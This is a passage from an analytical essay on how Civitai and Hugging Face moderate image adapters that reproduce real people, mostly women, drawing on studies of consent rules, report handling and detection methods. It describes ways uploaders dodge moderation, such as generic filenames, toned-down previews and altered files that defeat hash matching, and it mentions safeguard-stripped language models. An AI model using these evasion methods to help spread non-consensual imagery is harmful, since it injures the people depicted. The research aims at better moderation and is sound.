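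I doubt the rate would continue. One user had uploaded 975 of the models that Hawkins and colleagues found, and it is hard to imagine that person getting hundreds of permissions. Uploaders had earned about four cents a model in tips, so a verification fee of even one dollar would have put most of them off. A properly enforced consent rule would probably leave a small collection of models depicting the uploaders themselves, performers who license their likeness and a few willing celebrities. A company that expects so few models may reasonably decide that a total ban is simpler.

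Handling personal data is a more serious drawback. A host running the full check would handle identity documents, videos of faces, contact details and a record linking a legal name to a model, perhaps a sexual one. A leak could reveal the legal name of a performer who works under a stage name. The host could reduce the danger by paying a specialist company to check the documents, delete them and return only a yes or no. The host would still need to keep the signed permission, a file hash and some way to recognise the person if they came back to withdraw consent. People who refuse shouldn't have to hand over any documents, since a refusal or no answer is enough to keep the model off the site.

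Withdrawing consent doesn't remove copies of the model that people have already downloaded, and a person who agreed only to modest pictures can't make strangers keep to that limit. Agreeing to a public download is therefore close to agreeing to any use of the model, permanently, and the host should explain this before the person agrees. If the host kept the model on its own servers, it could enforce the person's limits much better and switch the model off later.

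A consent rule and a total ban both depend on finding uploaders who don't admit that their model depicts a real person. Maiberg doubted that automated systems could detect models of people who aren't well known.

### Lawful speech

Critics of a total ban point out that much of what it removes is lawful and harmless. Civitai's announced ban explicitly covered PG pictures and fan art. A satirist who wants to show a president asleep in a cabinet meeting loses a useful tool, as does a fan who wants to put a favourite actor in a different film. A consent rule hardly helps the satirist, because people with power have always disliked some pictures of themselves. A free society doesn't normally require their approval before someone makes such a picture.

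One reply is that Civitai is a private company, and its users can publish elsewhere. I give this some weight, but less than when Civitai was one of several large sites that accepted celebrity models. When the main image-model sites adopt similar restrictions within a few months, users have far fewer other places to publish.

A better reply is that the adapter, unlike a picture of the sleeping president, makes no point about him until someone uses it. Without it, the satirist can still draw him, edit a photograph or use a base model that can already produce his likeness. The reply is very strong for a private woman, because it is difficult to think of a public debate that requires strangers to have a downloadable model of her face. It is also awkward for supporters of removal, because if other tools are good enough for the satirist, many of them are good enough for someone making sexual images.

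This reply also doesn't defend Civitai's removal of pictures, which the company took down along with models. The argument from consent relies on the host being unable to see how a model is used after it is downloaded, but a host can see a picture on its own pages and judge whether it is sexual, deceptive or simply a joke about a politician. The risk of misuse after a download therefore doesn't justify removing PG pictures of real people, though Civitai may have had good business reasons for doing so, such as the cost of judging them one by one.

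## The case for an open repository that acts on reports

A consent rule requires staff to deal with every likeness model before anyone can download it. Hugging Face instead lets people publish first, and mostly looks at a model when someone complains. Several of its staff explained why in the company's 2023 *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*. They argued that open development spreads power over AI among many people, who can look for harms together, but admitted that it leaves less control over risk. They preferred to judge each model by its origin, how its developers had handled it and how people had used it.

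If users report a model as high-risk, Hugging Face considers four responses, which run from mild to strict:

- It can show the model less prominently in feeds and lists of trending models.
- It can ask the owner to turn on gating, which makes visitors request access or accept conditions before they download.
- It can ask the owner to make the model private.
- It can disable access.

The best argument for this approach is the number of models. Hugging Face had about 300,000 in August 2023 and over 2.9 million in July 2026, an average of roughly 2,400 new ones a day, and the current rate is probably higher. Checking 2,400 models at ten minutes each would take 400 hours of staff time a day, or fifty people working eight-hour shifts every day.

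If sites reviewed every model before publication, nearly all of the effort would go on files that have nothing to do with anyone's face. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, one of the ten most downloaded models in August 2023 was a speech-recognition model that a Brazilian PhD student had adapted from one of Facebook's. Under prior review, the student would have had to wait to publish it.

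A quick look at a file wouldn't tell a reviewer much either. According to the same study, hosts usually can't see what data a model was trained on, and a problem may become evident only once many people are using the model. Users will sometimes find such problems sooner than a reviewer who has ten minutes to check a file.

The study's main example is GPT-4chan, a language model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained on more than 130 million posts from an extremist message board and uploaded to Hugging Face in 2022. The site had no content policy that covered it. Three days later its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that he didn't support the experiment, but offered to leave the model up if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the features that let visitors run it with one click. Staff later blocked access completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and researchers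 could have used this one to study how to detect hate speech. The decision came quickly, and the people who made it had heard arguments from both sides.

The argument that a host has too many models to review is weaker if it reviews only the kinds that can reproduce a person. When Hawkins and colleagues did their study, a little more than 50,000 of Hugging Face's over 1.2 million models, or about 4%, turned text into images. If the share has stayed the same, around 100 of each day's new models are image models, and two or three people could spend ten minutes on each. Uploaders could avoid review by labelling an image adapter as something else, and voice models would need a separate check. Even so, having 2.9 million models is not a sufficient reason for a host to refuse to review a small, identifiable part of them.

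### The dispute over the content policy

Hugging Face's content policy applies to models as well as to pictures and text. The clauses that bear most closely on likeness models appear in ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, a May 2026 record from a service that archives companies' terms. They restrict:

- "Sexual Content used for harassment, bullying, or created without explicit consent"
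- Nude or sexual material involving children
- "Content that violates the privacy of a third party", such as a home or email address published without permission

404 Media quoted the first of these in July 2025 and concluded that nothing in the policy explicitly forbade models of real people. A likeness model produces sexual content only if someone uses it that way, so it is doubtful that an adapter trained on ordinary portraits counts as "Sexual Content".

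Hawkins and colleagues had instead judged that every model of an identifiable person they found on Hugging Face probably broke a separate prohibition on "Content published without the explicit consent of the people represented".

The likely explanation is that Hugging Face changed the wording. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, the current version is dated April 10, 2025. Hawkins and colleagues published their paper the following month, but their data ended in December 2024 and they had evidently read an earlier version. The date doesn't prove that Hugging Face dropped the broader clause that day, but it fits both readings well, and each was probably right about the version it was based on. ConductAtlas had recorded no further change by October 21, 2026.

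The change replaced what amounted to a consent rule, at least on paper, with something closer to a rule against sexual use. This departs from Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), in which the company called consent a "core value" and said it wanted the policy to address "how people's identities and expressions are represented".

Even so, the current wording doesn't oblige Hugging Face to keep likeness models, so leaving up a model of a woman who never agreed to it would be the company's own decision. ConductAtlas describes a further clause that lets the company moderate material that isn't clearly on its list, based on a case-by-case assessment of new risks.

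Hugging Face has also written a rule about what a model might be used to produce. Before uploading, users must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that others could use their content to generate child abuse or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas lists this as a duty on Australian users, so the company probably wrote it to satisfy Australian law. The rule doesn't mention sexual images of adults.

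GitHub, which is also a general repository, has a more direct rule banning projects that are "designed for, encourage, promote, support, or suggest" the use of AI tools to make non-consensual intimate imagery. Hugging Face could adopt similar wording and still wait for reports before acting. Moderators would then look at what the uploader had presented a model as being for, and would not have to decide whether a file of weights is itself sexual content.

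### Xi Jinping and Joe Biden

In late 2023 Hugging Face took down several models that let users generate audio of China's president, Xi Jinping, singing. A co-founder personally removed one of them, saying that making it for "political purposes" broke the terms of separate software it depended on, and that impersonation without consent was against Hugging Face's own terms (404 Media, *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*).

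404 Media then found that the site still had models that did essentially the same thing with the voice of Joe Biden, then the US president. Both of the co-founder's reasons seem to apply to those models too, since Biden was at least as political a subject as Xi and is very unlikely to have given permission.

The difference may have an innocent explanation: somebody had complained about the Xi models and nobody had complained about the Biden ones. A site that acts only on reports will regularly produce such inconsistencies. However, once a journalist has published the comparison, the host knows about both sets of models, so a lack of complaints no longer explains the difference.

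The less innocent explanation is that Hugging Face wanted to please the Chinese government. China had blocked the site, and only weeks earlier the company had confirmed the block and called it "regrettable". The timing suggests this explanation but doesn't prove it. Hugging Face could have settled the question by publishing who had reported the models, or at least whether a government had.

The case also supports Hawkins and colleagues' reading of the old policy, because in 2023 a Hugging Face co-founder treated a lack of consent as a sufficient reason to remove a likeness model that had nothing sexual about it. Hugging Face thus once applied the rule to satire of a head of state. At the end of 2024, the site still hosted almost 200 image models of real people, nearly all of them women.

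### What the company did with reports from journalists

By July 2025 Hugging Face had over 5,000 likeness models that users had copied from Civitai, and it did not answer 404 Media's questions about them. More than a week after 404 Media's story, Transformer found the models still up. Dozens had explicit filenames and were plainly for making pornography of female celebrities. One was for sexual content with a teenage-looking likeness of an actress, and had been on the site for almost five months.

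Transformer asked Hugging Face for comment. Its head of communications replied that the team was "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines", and invited the reporters to flag any they knew of on the site or by email. She did not respond when they asked whether Hugging Face was looking for such models itself, or why it had done nothing since 404 Media's story.

Shortly before publication, Transformer sent the company the addresses of every page it had reviewed. In its update of July 24 it reported the following:

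- Hugging Face had removed some of the models but not all of them.
- A video model of the same actress was still available. Its description referred to a film released when she was 15.
- The most prolific uploaders still had their accounts.
- A brief further search found many more models from those accounts that were clearly for deepfake pornography.

This is the most informative test of the policy, because Transformer did what a system based on reports relies on people to do. It found the files, explained what was wrong with them and supplied the exact addresses. Hugging Face may have had a reason to keep some of them, for example that a description mentioning a pink dress isn't sexual content, but it gave none. Its staff could also have found the other models in a few minutes, without new technology, by opening the profiles of the people whose files they had just deleted.

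The company had set a higher standard in its public statements. In 2024 a group of its executives wrote in *Teen Vogue* that non-consensual deepfake pornography was a "massively harmful practice" that had to end, and that "responsibility lies with society as a whole", which includes the people who host the files.

### The Senate letter of July 2026

A year later the pressure came from governments. On July 30, 2026, Senator Hassan of New Hampshire, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Delangue in response to the AI Forensics audit of Hugging Face's Spaces and WIRED's report on it. Loupia (2026) reported in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's High Commissioner for Children referred the matter the same week to the European Commission, the French police's reporting service for online content and the French media regulator.

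Hassan first asked what "review and approval process" Hugging Face applied before an image-editing Space or another outside developer's tool became public. She also asked how the company made sure those tools complied with its policies, and how it identified and responded to prompts that violated those policies. She wanted separate answers on safeguards for adults and for children.

Hassan also asked how many tools the company had identified as capable of making non-consensual intimate imagery, and how many it had removed or otherwise acted against. These numbers would be useful because nobody outside the company can currently tell whether reports usually lead to removals or only do so when a journalist is involved.

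Most of the letter is about tools that run on the site, so a full reply might contain little about adapters that people download and run at home. The exception is the last question, in which Hassan asked how people can notify Hugging Face that someone has used a "Space, model, repository, or other tools" to make intimate images of them. A senator had to ask this even though the content policy sets out a detailed procedure for copyright complaints, including the 14 business days that a claimant has to take legal action after the uploader objects.

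Hassan asked for a reply by August 20, and Hugging Face does not appear to have published one. But according to her letter, the company had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools adopt safeguards, and had said it was working on the problem.

There is little public sign of change since then. Hugging Face removed some pages promoting "nudifying" services after WIRED contacted the company, although WIRED couldn't tell whether its inquiry prompted the removals. A researcher at the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies online manipulation, told WIRED that dozens of models naming real people were still on the site. Their sample pictures were suggestive rather than explicit, and he thought this was because uploaders had learned what might attract a moderator.

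Enforcement was still uneven in November, at least for another kind of model: language models that users had stripped of their safeguards. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that Hugging Face had taken down one in October whose title advertised it for offensive hacking. It left up others with similar descriptions, including more unrestricted models from the same uploader, and didn't explain the difference. Transformer had found much the same with likeness models 16 months earlier. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face gives the company a much richer owner, so a lack of money will be a poor excuse for uneven enforcement in future.

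### Who can report a likeness model

Reporting works well when many people see a model and some of them dislike it. GPT-4chan came with a popular video, which brought its critics to the page within days. But people who go looking for the worst likeness models generally want to use them and have no reason to report them.

Other visitors may not realise that a model reproduces a real person. 404 Media found that many of the models from Civitai had names such as "LORA" or "Test model" on Hugging Face, and nothing on their pages showed whose face they reproduced. Searching for a celebrity's name wouldn't bring them up, so the women depicted couldn't find them that way either. 404 Media identified them only because Wagner and Cetinic had supplied a list of the models that Civitai had deleted.

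Famous people have agents and lawyers who might come across a list like that, but most targets probably don't. In the AI Forensics experiment with image-editing Spaces, Bouchaud and Semenzin found that recognisable people accounted for only 3.6% of requests. Those Spaces alter a photograph and need no likeness model, so the share could be quite different for adapters. Even so, the finding suggests that the people with the most reason to complain may not be able to.

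Someone who does find a model of herself may also be reluctant to report it. Under instructions Hugging Face published in 2023, a user must log in to report a model, and the report opens a conversation on the model's page, where its owner is expected to respond. This works for telling a researcher about a flaw in a translation model, but a woman reporting a model of herself would be writing in public to the person who had copied her face. If the file had a generic name, her report would also reveal to every visitor whose face it was. She could avoid this by reporting the model by email, if she knew the address existed.

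Delay also matters because removing a model after a report doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. Hawkins and colleagues recorded about 78,000 downloads a month for the 197 likeness models they found on Hugging Face, or roughly 400 each. At that rate, people would download a model about 2,000 times in five months. The average is a rough guide, since a few popular files may account for many of the downloads and some downloads are probably repeats.

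Defenders of the open repository can accept most of this and still oppose review of every upload. Several of the failures came after Hugging Face had received a report, and the company could correct them without making researchers wait. It could give people a private way to complain about models of themselves, check an uploader's other files whenever it removes one, and suspend repeat offenders. Hawkins and colleagues suggest banning users because a small group makes so many of these models. These measures would probably remove many likeness models for each report, but Hugging Face would still have to search for uploaders whose files have never been reported.

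## Whom the models depict and what they are made for

A host can reasonably keep likeness models and deal with misuse if they are general tools that a few people misuse, but waiting for complaints makes much less sense if most people want them for sexual images. Researchers have measured fairly well whom the models depicted, mainly on Civitai before it banned them in May 2025. They know much less about what people did with the files.

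### Counts from before the ban

*Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) collected the public records of 87,042 models that users had posted by mid-December 2023. Civitai had flagged 13,516 of them (15.5%) as depicting a real person. In January 2025, Wagner and Cetinic found the person-of-interest flag on 33,804 of 221,304 adapters (15.3%). At the end of 2024, Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models that uploaders themselves had tagged "Celebrity". People had downloaded those models 14.9 million times.

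The number of likeness models on Civitai therefore grew about two and a half times in a year, while their share of the site's models hardly changed. Most of the other models had nothing to do with real people. Wagner and Cetinic found the tag "character" on half of all models and "anime" on about a third.

The two later counts are reassuringly close, but they aren't independent, because both relied largely on uploaders to label their own work. An unlabeled likeness model would be missing from both.

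Hawkins and colleagues also labelled a smaller set of models by hand. They searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in the name, and removed copies of the base models. They also removed models with fewer than 250 total downloads on Civitai or fewer than 10 a month on Hugging Face. On Civitai they kept only LoRA adapters. They judged that 2,081 of the remaining 15,349 models were meant to reproduce an identifiable person, based on each model's name and description.

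| Count | Data up to | How the researchers found likeness models | Likeness models | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | December 2023 | Civitai's real-person flag | 13,516 | 87,042 models |
| Hawkins and colleagues, by tag | December 2024 | "Celebrity" tag | 34,439 | All Civitai models |
| Hawkins and colleagues, by hand | December 2024 | Names and descriptions | 2,081 | 15,349 models on two sites |
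| Wagner and Cetinic | January 2025 | Person-of-interest flag | 33,804 | 221,304 adapters |

In the hand-labelled set from Civitai, 35% of the Flux adapters were likeness models, compared with 11% of the Stable Diffusion adapters. For Flux adapters uploaded in December 2024, the figure was 44.3%. That figure covers only Flux adapters, and apparently only those that passed the 250-download filter. Adapters uploaded in December had just a few weeks to reach 250 downloads, so the figure probably describes adapters that became popular quickly better than it describes uploads in general.

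The newest count, which includes the year after the ban, comes from *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026). They searched eight hubs for image models whose descriptions presented them as being for uses the hubs prohibit or restrict. By the end of May 2026 they had found 23,947, of which they classed 935 as likeness models. This does not show a fall from the earlier 34,000, because they searched with 99 keywords such as "nudify" and could easily have missed a model with only a person's name on its page. They also counted copies on different hubs separately. The 935 are best treated as a minimum for models that were easy to find.

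### Women, mostly famous

In the hand-labelled set, 2,006 of the 2,081 likeness models (96%) depicted women, judging by the names. Models of women also received 98% of the downloads on Civitai. Of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups. Forty-six of the 100 depicted people from film and television, 25 musicians, 14 adult performers and 13 internet personalities.

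The 96% may overstate the imbalance among all likeness models, because the researchers had removed those that few people downloaded. Wei and colleagues set no minimum number of downloads, and found 3,916 models of actresses and 717 of actors, or about 5.5 to one. The ratio was 27 to one in the hand-labelled set and about nine to one in the bounties that Ghosh and colleagues collected. Men evidently made up a larger share of the models people created than of the models people downloaded.

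Some of the imbalance was typical of Civitai in general. Wagner and Cetinic used software to estimate age and gender in a sample of about 40,000 pictures from the site, and found six women for every man. The popular likeness models were much more skewed towards women. Demand for pictures of women isn't necessarily demand for sexual pictures, but if satire and fan art explained most of it, one would expect far more politicians, footballers and male film stars.

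To find out who the people were, Wagner and Cetinic used three language models, in the following steps:

1. They cleaned up each file's name by removing version numbers, emojis and terms such as "LoRA", and by turning disguised spellings back into ordinary letters.
2. A program for recognising names picked out the person's name.
3. Mistral Small, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 each received that name and the model's tags. Each had to give the person's full name, main country, gender and up to three professions, or answer "unknown" if unsure.
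4. The researchers kept an answer only if at least two of the language models agreed on the name and country, and all three agreed on the gender.
5. They removed fictional characters and models trained on several people, then merged all the models of the same person.

This left 8,243 people. Actors were the largest group among both women and men. The second-largest group was adult performers among the women and public figures among the men. The most common countries were the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan.

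The true number of people was probably much higher. A year earlier, Wei and colleagues had used ChatGPT to extract names from the descriptions of likeness models, and found 8,297 different names in 10,170 models. Their method was looser and included some fictional characters, but Civitai added about 20,000 likeness models in the following year, and some of those probably depicted people who didn't already have one.

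Wagner and Cetinic's method also leaves out people without a public record, because a language model can identify only people who appear in its training data. A woman with a small online following would usually come back as "unknown" and drop out of the list of professions, so the list can't show how many of the models depicted private individuals.

Hawkins and colleagues found 1,165 "Celebrity" models with an Instagram tag, 504 with a YouTube tag, 317 with a Twitch tag and 287 with a TikTok tag. Some of the people depicted were not celebrities in the usual sense, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Wang and colleagues found 16 models presented as depicting a named online creator and as trained on pictures from that person's own social media. Citing press reports, *Moderating Model Marketplaces* describes people training pornographic models on pictures from Reddit communities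 where members post amateur photographs of themselves.

A public hub is also a poor place to look for models of private people, because someone who trains one for his own use has little reason to upload it. Thousands of strangers may want a model of a film star, but almost nobody wants one of somebody else's colleague. The small number of models of private people on Civitai therefore doesn't show that few were made.

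### The uploaders

The 34,439 "Celebrity" models came from 2,804 accounts, including the one with 975 uploads. Of the others, 1,397 had posted one model each, together 4% of the total. The remaining 1,406 had posted about 32,000 models, an average of roughly 23 each.

Many of the people who posted a single model may have been making one of themselves or a relative, as Maier did, but that explanation doesn't fit someone who posts 23 models under a "Celebrity" tag. That number of uploads is equally consistent with a devoted fan, a hobbyist who likes the technical work, or someone supplying other people with material for pornography.

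### Signs of sexual purpose

Hawkins and colleagues decided on ethical grounds not to generate any pictures, so they couldn't test what the models produced. They looked instead for signs of sexual purpose in the text that accompanied each file. These were the relevant tags on the 34,439 "Celebrity" models:

- "sexy": 4,998 (14.5%)
- "pornstar": 2,975 (8.6%)
- "porn": 221 (0.6%)
- "breasts": 85 (0.2%)
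- "nude": 77 (0.2%)
- "nsfw": 46 (0.1%)

Because a model can have several tags, the share with at least one of these tags was between 14.5%, if the tags overlapped as much as possible, and 24%, if they didn't overlap at all. At least three quarters of the models had none of them.

The low numbers for "nude" and "nsfw" are very weak evidence that most of the models were innocent. Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people, so those tags would have drawn a moderator's attention. The numbers would be low even if most uploaders had bad intentions, because those uploaders had a good reason to avoid the tags.

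The tag "sexy" is weak evidence in the other direction. Wagner and Cetinic found that 21% of all Civitai models tagged "woman" were also tagged "sexy", compared with 1.3% of those tagged "man", so the "Celebrity" models had the tag less often than models of women in general. They also suspect that popular tags made a model easier to find. If so, some uploaders would have added "sexy" to attract downloads, whatever the model was for.

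The "pornstar" tag is more informative, although it describes the person's job rather than the file. In the hand-labelled set, 257 of the 2,081 likeness models (12%) also counted as sexual, usually because they depicted an adult performer. None of the Flux models among them had an explicit term in its name, though many had hints such as "(18+)". Most people who download a model of an adult performer probably want sexual pictures. The performer may well object, since she agreed to and was paid for only particular films.

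Word counts from the descriptions are harder to interpret. The word "porn" appeared 765 times in the descriptions of "Celebrity" models and "sex" 722 times, but some uploaders used these words to ask people not to make pornography. Hawkins and colleagues found no technical measures to enforce such requests.

Wagner and Cetinic also examined the training captions left in the files. They could identify the kind of program that wrote the captions for about 11,000 of the 40,000 most downloaded models on Civitai. One common program, CLIP Interrogator, writes full sentences and has no explicit sexual terms in its vocabulary. Others write short tags from Danbooru, an anime image board whose more than 35,000 tags include many sexual terms. Of the models of real people, 42.6% included Danbooru tags.

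The 42.6% is better evidence about the tools hobbyists used than about what they wanted from a particular model. It is not the share of models with sexual captions, because the same vocabulary includes "red dress" and "white background", and a program that uses it will describe a woman's body even when the picture is modest. One example set of captions in Wagner and Cetinic's paper lists "breasts" alongside "kimono" and "sword". About half of all the models with readable captions had at least one tag from the vocabulary's sex category, but the researchers don't give a separate figure for models of real people.

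### What people made with them

Researchers need the pictures or the prompts to learn how often people used the models, because a count of files can establish only what people were able to do with them.

The largest collection of pictures from before the ban is the one that users posted on Civitai. Wei and colleagues matched 2.7 million posted images to the models behind them, and found 149,227 that people had made with likeness models. They then worked out how many of these Civitai had labelled NSFW, by the occupation of the person depicted:

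| Occupation | Images | Labelled NSFW |
|---|---|---|
| Actress | 50,843 | 9.7% |
| Model | 19,323 | 13.3% |
| Actor | 7,877 | 3.4% |
| Singer | 7,296 | 10.4% |
| Internet influencer | 3,323 | 13.1% |
| Pornographic performer | 2,376 | 18.6% |
| Streamer | 1,745 | 15.7% |

Across the ten most common occupations, the share is about 10%. That is the share that appeared on Civitai despite its rule. The share was very likely higher among pictures that people kept to themselves or posted elsewhere, but the data don't indicate how much higher.

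The differences between occupations are probably more useful than the overall figure, because the same rule applied to everyone. Pictures of actresses were almost three times as likely to have the label as pictures of actors. Pictures of less famous women, the streamers and influencers, had it somewhat more often than pictures of actresses. Part of the gap between women and men may come from the software. Wagner and Cetinic point out that such classifiers wrongly mark pictures of women as explicit more often than pictures of men.

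In Wei and colleagues' data, likeness models were less popular than other models, averaging 582 downloads and 11 posted images each, against 1,539 and 28 for the rest. Both kinds therefore had roughly one posted image for every 50 to 55 downloads. If people had been hiding nearly everything they made with likeness models, one might expect far fewer posted images per download. This is only weak evidence in the models' favour, because half of them had seven images or fewer, many of which were probably the uploader's own samples, and a user could post a modest picture and keep the sexual ones private.

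The same data give little evidence that satire is a common use. Wei and colleagues note that a satirical picture of a politician may be harmless, but they found only 841 images of politicians, compared with more than 50,000 of actresses.

Forums where people exchange sexual fakes provide the opposite kind of evidence. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) examined 282,154 comments from threads on the anonymous forum 4chan that were devoted to making non-consensual sexual images. The comments were posted between June and November 2025, after Civitai's ban. Users had shared 156 LoRA files there to reproduce 141 famous women. The files were almost certainly meant for making such images, because people shared them in threads that existed for that purpose. But they are very few compared with the tens of thousands once on Civitai, and the study can't show what people outside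 these threads did with theirs.

In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) examined finished images and videos from 41 days of posts on a 4chan board for adult requests, from late January to early March 2026. They used software to sort the images by whether they were sexual and whether AI had made or altered them. They checked 200 of the 8,203 videos by hand and, because over 98% of those were AI-generated sexual content, counted all the videos as such. In total they had 24,105 sexual images and videos.

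About 56% of these depicted people who were not celebrities, even though Cui and colleagues counted anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform as a celebrity. The figure comes from a language model whose labels matched human labels on 88 of 100 test images. If all of its mistakes were failures to recognise minor celebrities, the true share would be about 44%. Ordinary people may therefore not have been the majority, but they were clearly a very large part.

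However, the fine-tuned models that people shared on the board were overwhelmingly of female celebrities. This is probably because people who wanted a sexual picture of an acquaintance mostly didn't use a shared likeness model, since they could alter or animate a single photograph or train an adapter themselves. Cui and colleagues estimated which base model had produced an image and attributed a little over 42% of the images to the Stable Diffusion family, but this doesn't show whether the maker had added a likeness adapter. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a hub that removes likeness models will mainly protect actresses, singers and influencers, and will do less for the private women who appear in many of the fakes.

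Records from image-generation services would avoid some of these problems, because they include pictures that users never posted. The public has seen only fragments. The OctoML material included prompts but no total to compare them with, and the AI Forensics experiment covered image editors instead of likeness models. Civitai was able to count how often people combined a likeness model with a sexual prompt on its own generator, but the academic studies of the site couldn't because they used public records.

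It is therefore unknown whether most uses of likeness models were sexual, but a host may not need to know. If one in a hundred of the 14.9 million downloads led to a sexual picture of the person depicted, that would still be about 149,000 downloads. Someone who regards the models as general tools has to show that the other uses were valuable enough to justify harm on that scale. Self-portraits and satire account for little of what researchers have found, and the main innocent use was probably fans making pictures of actresses and singers they liked.

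## Whether a site can recognise a model of a real person

A site has to find likeness models among its other files before it can apply any rule about them. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that software can often work out from an adapter alone what kind of subject it reproduces, and can sometimes recover the face. It is much harder to tell whether the face belongs to a real person, and inspecting the file can't show whether that person agreed to the model.

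### What the uploader provides

A site can most easily check the model's name, tags and description. Software can compare them with a list of well-known people almost instantly, and a moderator can settle many doubtful cases by reading the page. This works because most uploaders want strangers to find their models, and few people will download a model of an actress if they can't tell who she is. It fails when the uploader has another way of telling people who the model depicts, or when the person isn't on any list. A list also causes false alarms, because some private people and fictional characters share a celebrity's name.

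The uploader's declaration, on which Civitai's person-of-interest flag largely depended, takes even less effort to use. Since the ban of May 2025, however, uploaders who answer honestly lose the model, so few have a reason to do so. Names and tags become less useful for the same reason, which means that a stricter rule weakens the evidence a host uses to enforce it.

Preview pictures are harder to falsify without putting off the people the uploader wants to attract. Face-matching software turns each face into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for known people. Two pictures of the same person give similar lists. Each comparison needs very little computing, but the host has to collect the reference faces. It could gather photographs of actresses and singers fairly easily, but to recognise private women it would need a face database of the general public, which would itself be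 a serious intrusion. A less intrusive option is to let people register their own faces, though this protects only those who have heard of the service.

An uploader can also leave out the previews or use ones that show somebody else. Even when a preview shows the right person, software trained on photographs may find it hard to recognise them. In *What Lurks Within*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a general image classifier on celebrity photographs. It classified 89.2% of real photographs correctly, but they found that such classifiers did much worse on generated pictures. Purpose-built face-matching software would probably do better.

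### What the file contains

Training software often leaves notes in the finished file, including captions and trigger words. A host can read them without running the model. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, examined 63,288 image adapters from a large hosting site to see how much these notes reveal. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.) About 21% of the adapters were made with a program that records detailed notes, including how often each caption occurred. Another 45% were made with a program that records only the base model, the amount of training and a single trigger.

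If the trigger word is a person's name, the site has a strong clue about who the model reproduces. But 12.4% of the adapters with detailed notes used a rare or made-up word instead, and an uploader can remove or change the notes. Captions written by automatic tagging programs may not help, since they can describe a picture without identifying anyone.

A host can use a file hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, to recognise a model it already knows about. SHA-256, a common method of computing one, turns the word "hello" into a code that begins 2cf24dba. Every exact copy of the word gives the same code, but "Hello" with a capital H gives a completely different one, beginning 185f8db3. Adapter files work the same way, so after removing a model, a host can store its code and refuse any upload that matches. The check takes seconds, false matches practically never happen, and hosts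 can exchange lists of codes without exchanging the models.

However, a newly trained model isn't on any list, even if it depicts someone whose earlier model the host removed. Changing one of the millions of numbers in a file also gives it a completely new code, although the face it generates looks the same. Someone who converts an adapter to a more compact format will therefore defeat the match without meaning to.

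### Test images

A host could load the adapter into its base model, generate pictures and see whose face appears. This tests the model's output rather than relying on what the uploader wrote, but the host needs a prompt that makes the model produce the face. Yuan and colleagues found that most of the roughly 100,000 Civitai adapters whose records they collected listed no trigger word.

They also trained their own celebrity models and measured how well test images could show whether a model could reproduce one named person. With simple prompts, their classifier took about 75 seconds and was right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With software that searched for better prompts, the check took about 19 minutes and was right 75% of the time. At the slower speed, checking Civitai's 221,304 adapters for a single person would take one graphics card about eight years, or a hundred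 cards about a month.

The legal problem is most serious where the subject may be a child. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, point out that the law in several jurisdictions, including the United States, prohibits attempts to generate child sexual abuse material, whatever the intention and whether or not they succeed. A host therefore can't legally enter a sexual prompt to test whether a model will produce such material. With a likeness model, the host may not know how old the person was in the training photographs. Portnoff (2025), in *Safety by Design for Generative AI*, slides from the child-protection charity Thorn, lists "legal ambiguity" about testing image and video models as an obstacle, along with a lack of methods that work at scale.

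For adults, a host can avoid much of the problem by prompting the model only for a clothed portrait, which is enough to recognise a face. The host would still be making a new picture of someone who may object to that, and an adapter trained on explicit photographs might produce a nude even from a modest prompt. To find out how well a model makes sexual pictures of its subject, the host would have to make non-consensual intimate imagery, and staff might have to look at it. Software could compare the faces and delete the pictures before anyone sees them, but it would need a reference photo of the person.

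### Reading the adapter

Several research groups have tried to avoid finished pictures by examining the adapter's weights or how it changes the base model's calculations. The method of Yuan and colleagues, called PAIA, checks for one person at a time:

1. The host takes about ten pictures of the person and adds random noise to them.
2. The base model and the adapted model each estimate the noise.
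3. The host calculates D = ‖e′ − e‖² − ‖e₀ − e‖², where e is the noise it added, e′ is the adapted model's estimate and e₀ is the base model's.
4. Software compares D with the values for unrelated pictures.

If the adapter has learned the person's face, the adapted model should do relatively well on her pictures, so D should be unusually low. PAIA was right 94% of the time on 174 celebrity models from Civitai. Based on the published rates, it correctly matched 162 models to their subjects and made nine false matches in 174 checks against unrelated pictures.

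PAIA would be very useful to a host that wants to know whether an unlabelled model depicts a woman who has complained and sent photographs, but it is a poor way to find out who a model depicts when the host has no particular person in mind. Wagner and Cetinic identified 8,243 people among Civitai's likeness models. Checking one upload against all of them would take about 124 hours at PAIA's best speed of 54 seconds per person, and would produce more than 400 false matches at the same error rate.

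Africa and colleagues need no photographs of the person. Their method uses the correction BA that an adapter adds to a layer's weights, and they explain it with a simplified case:

BA = γwaᵀ

Here a is the pattern in the layer's input that switches the correction on, w is the direction in which the correction pushes the layer's output, and γ is its strength. Making the adapter four times as strong changes γ but not the direction of w. A real correction is more complicated, but standard linear algebra can extract its main output direction. The researchers joined these directions across layers and trained a simple classifier on them. The classifier can check an adapter without a prompt, picture or graphics card.

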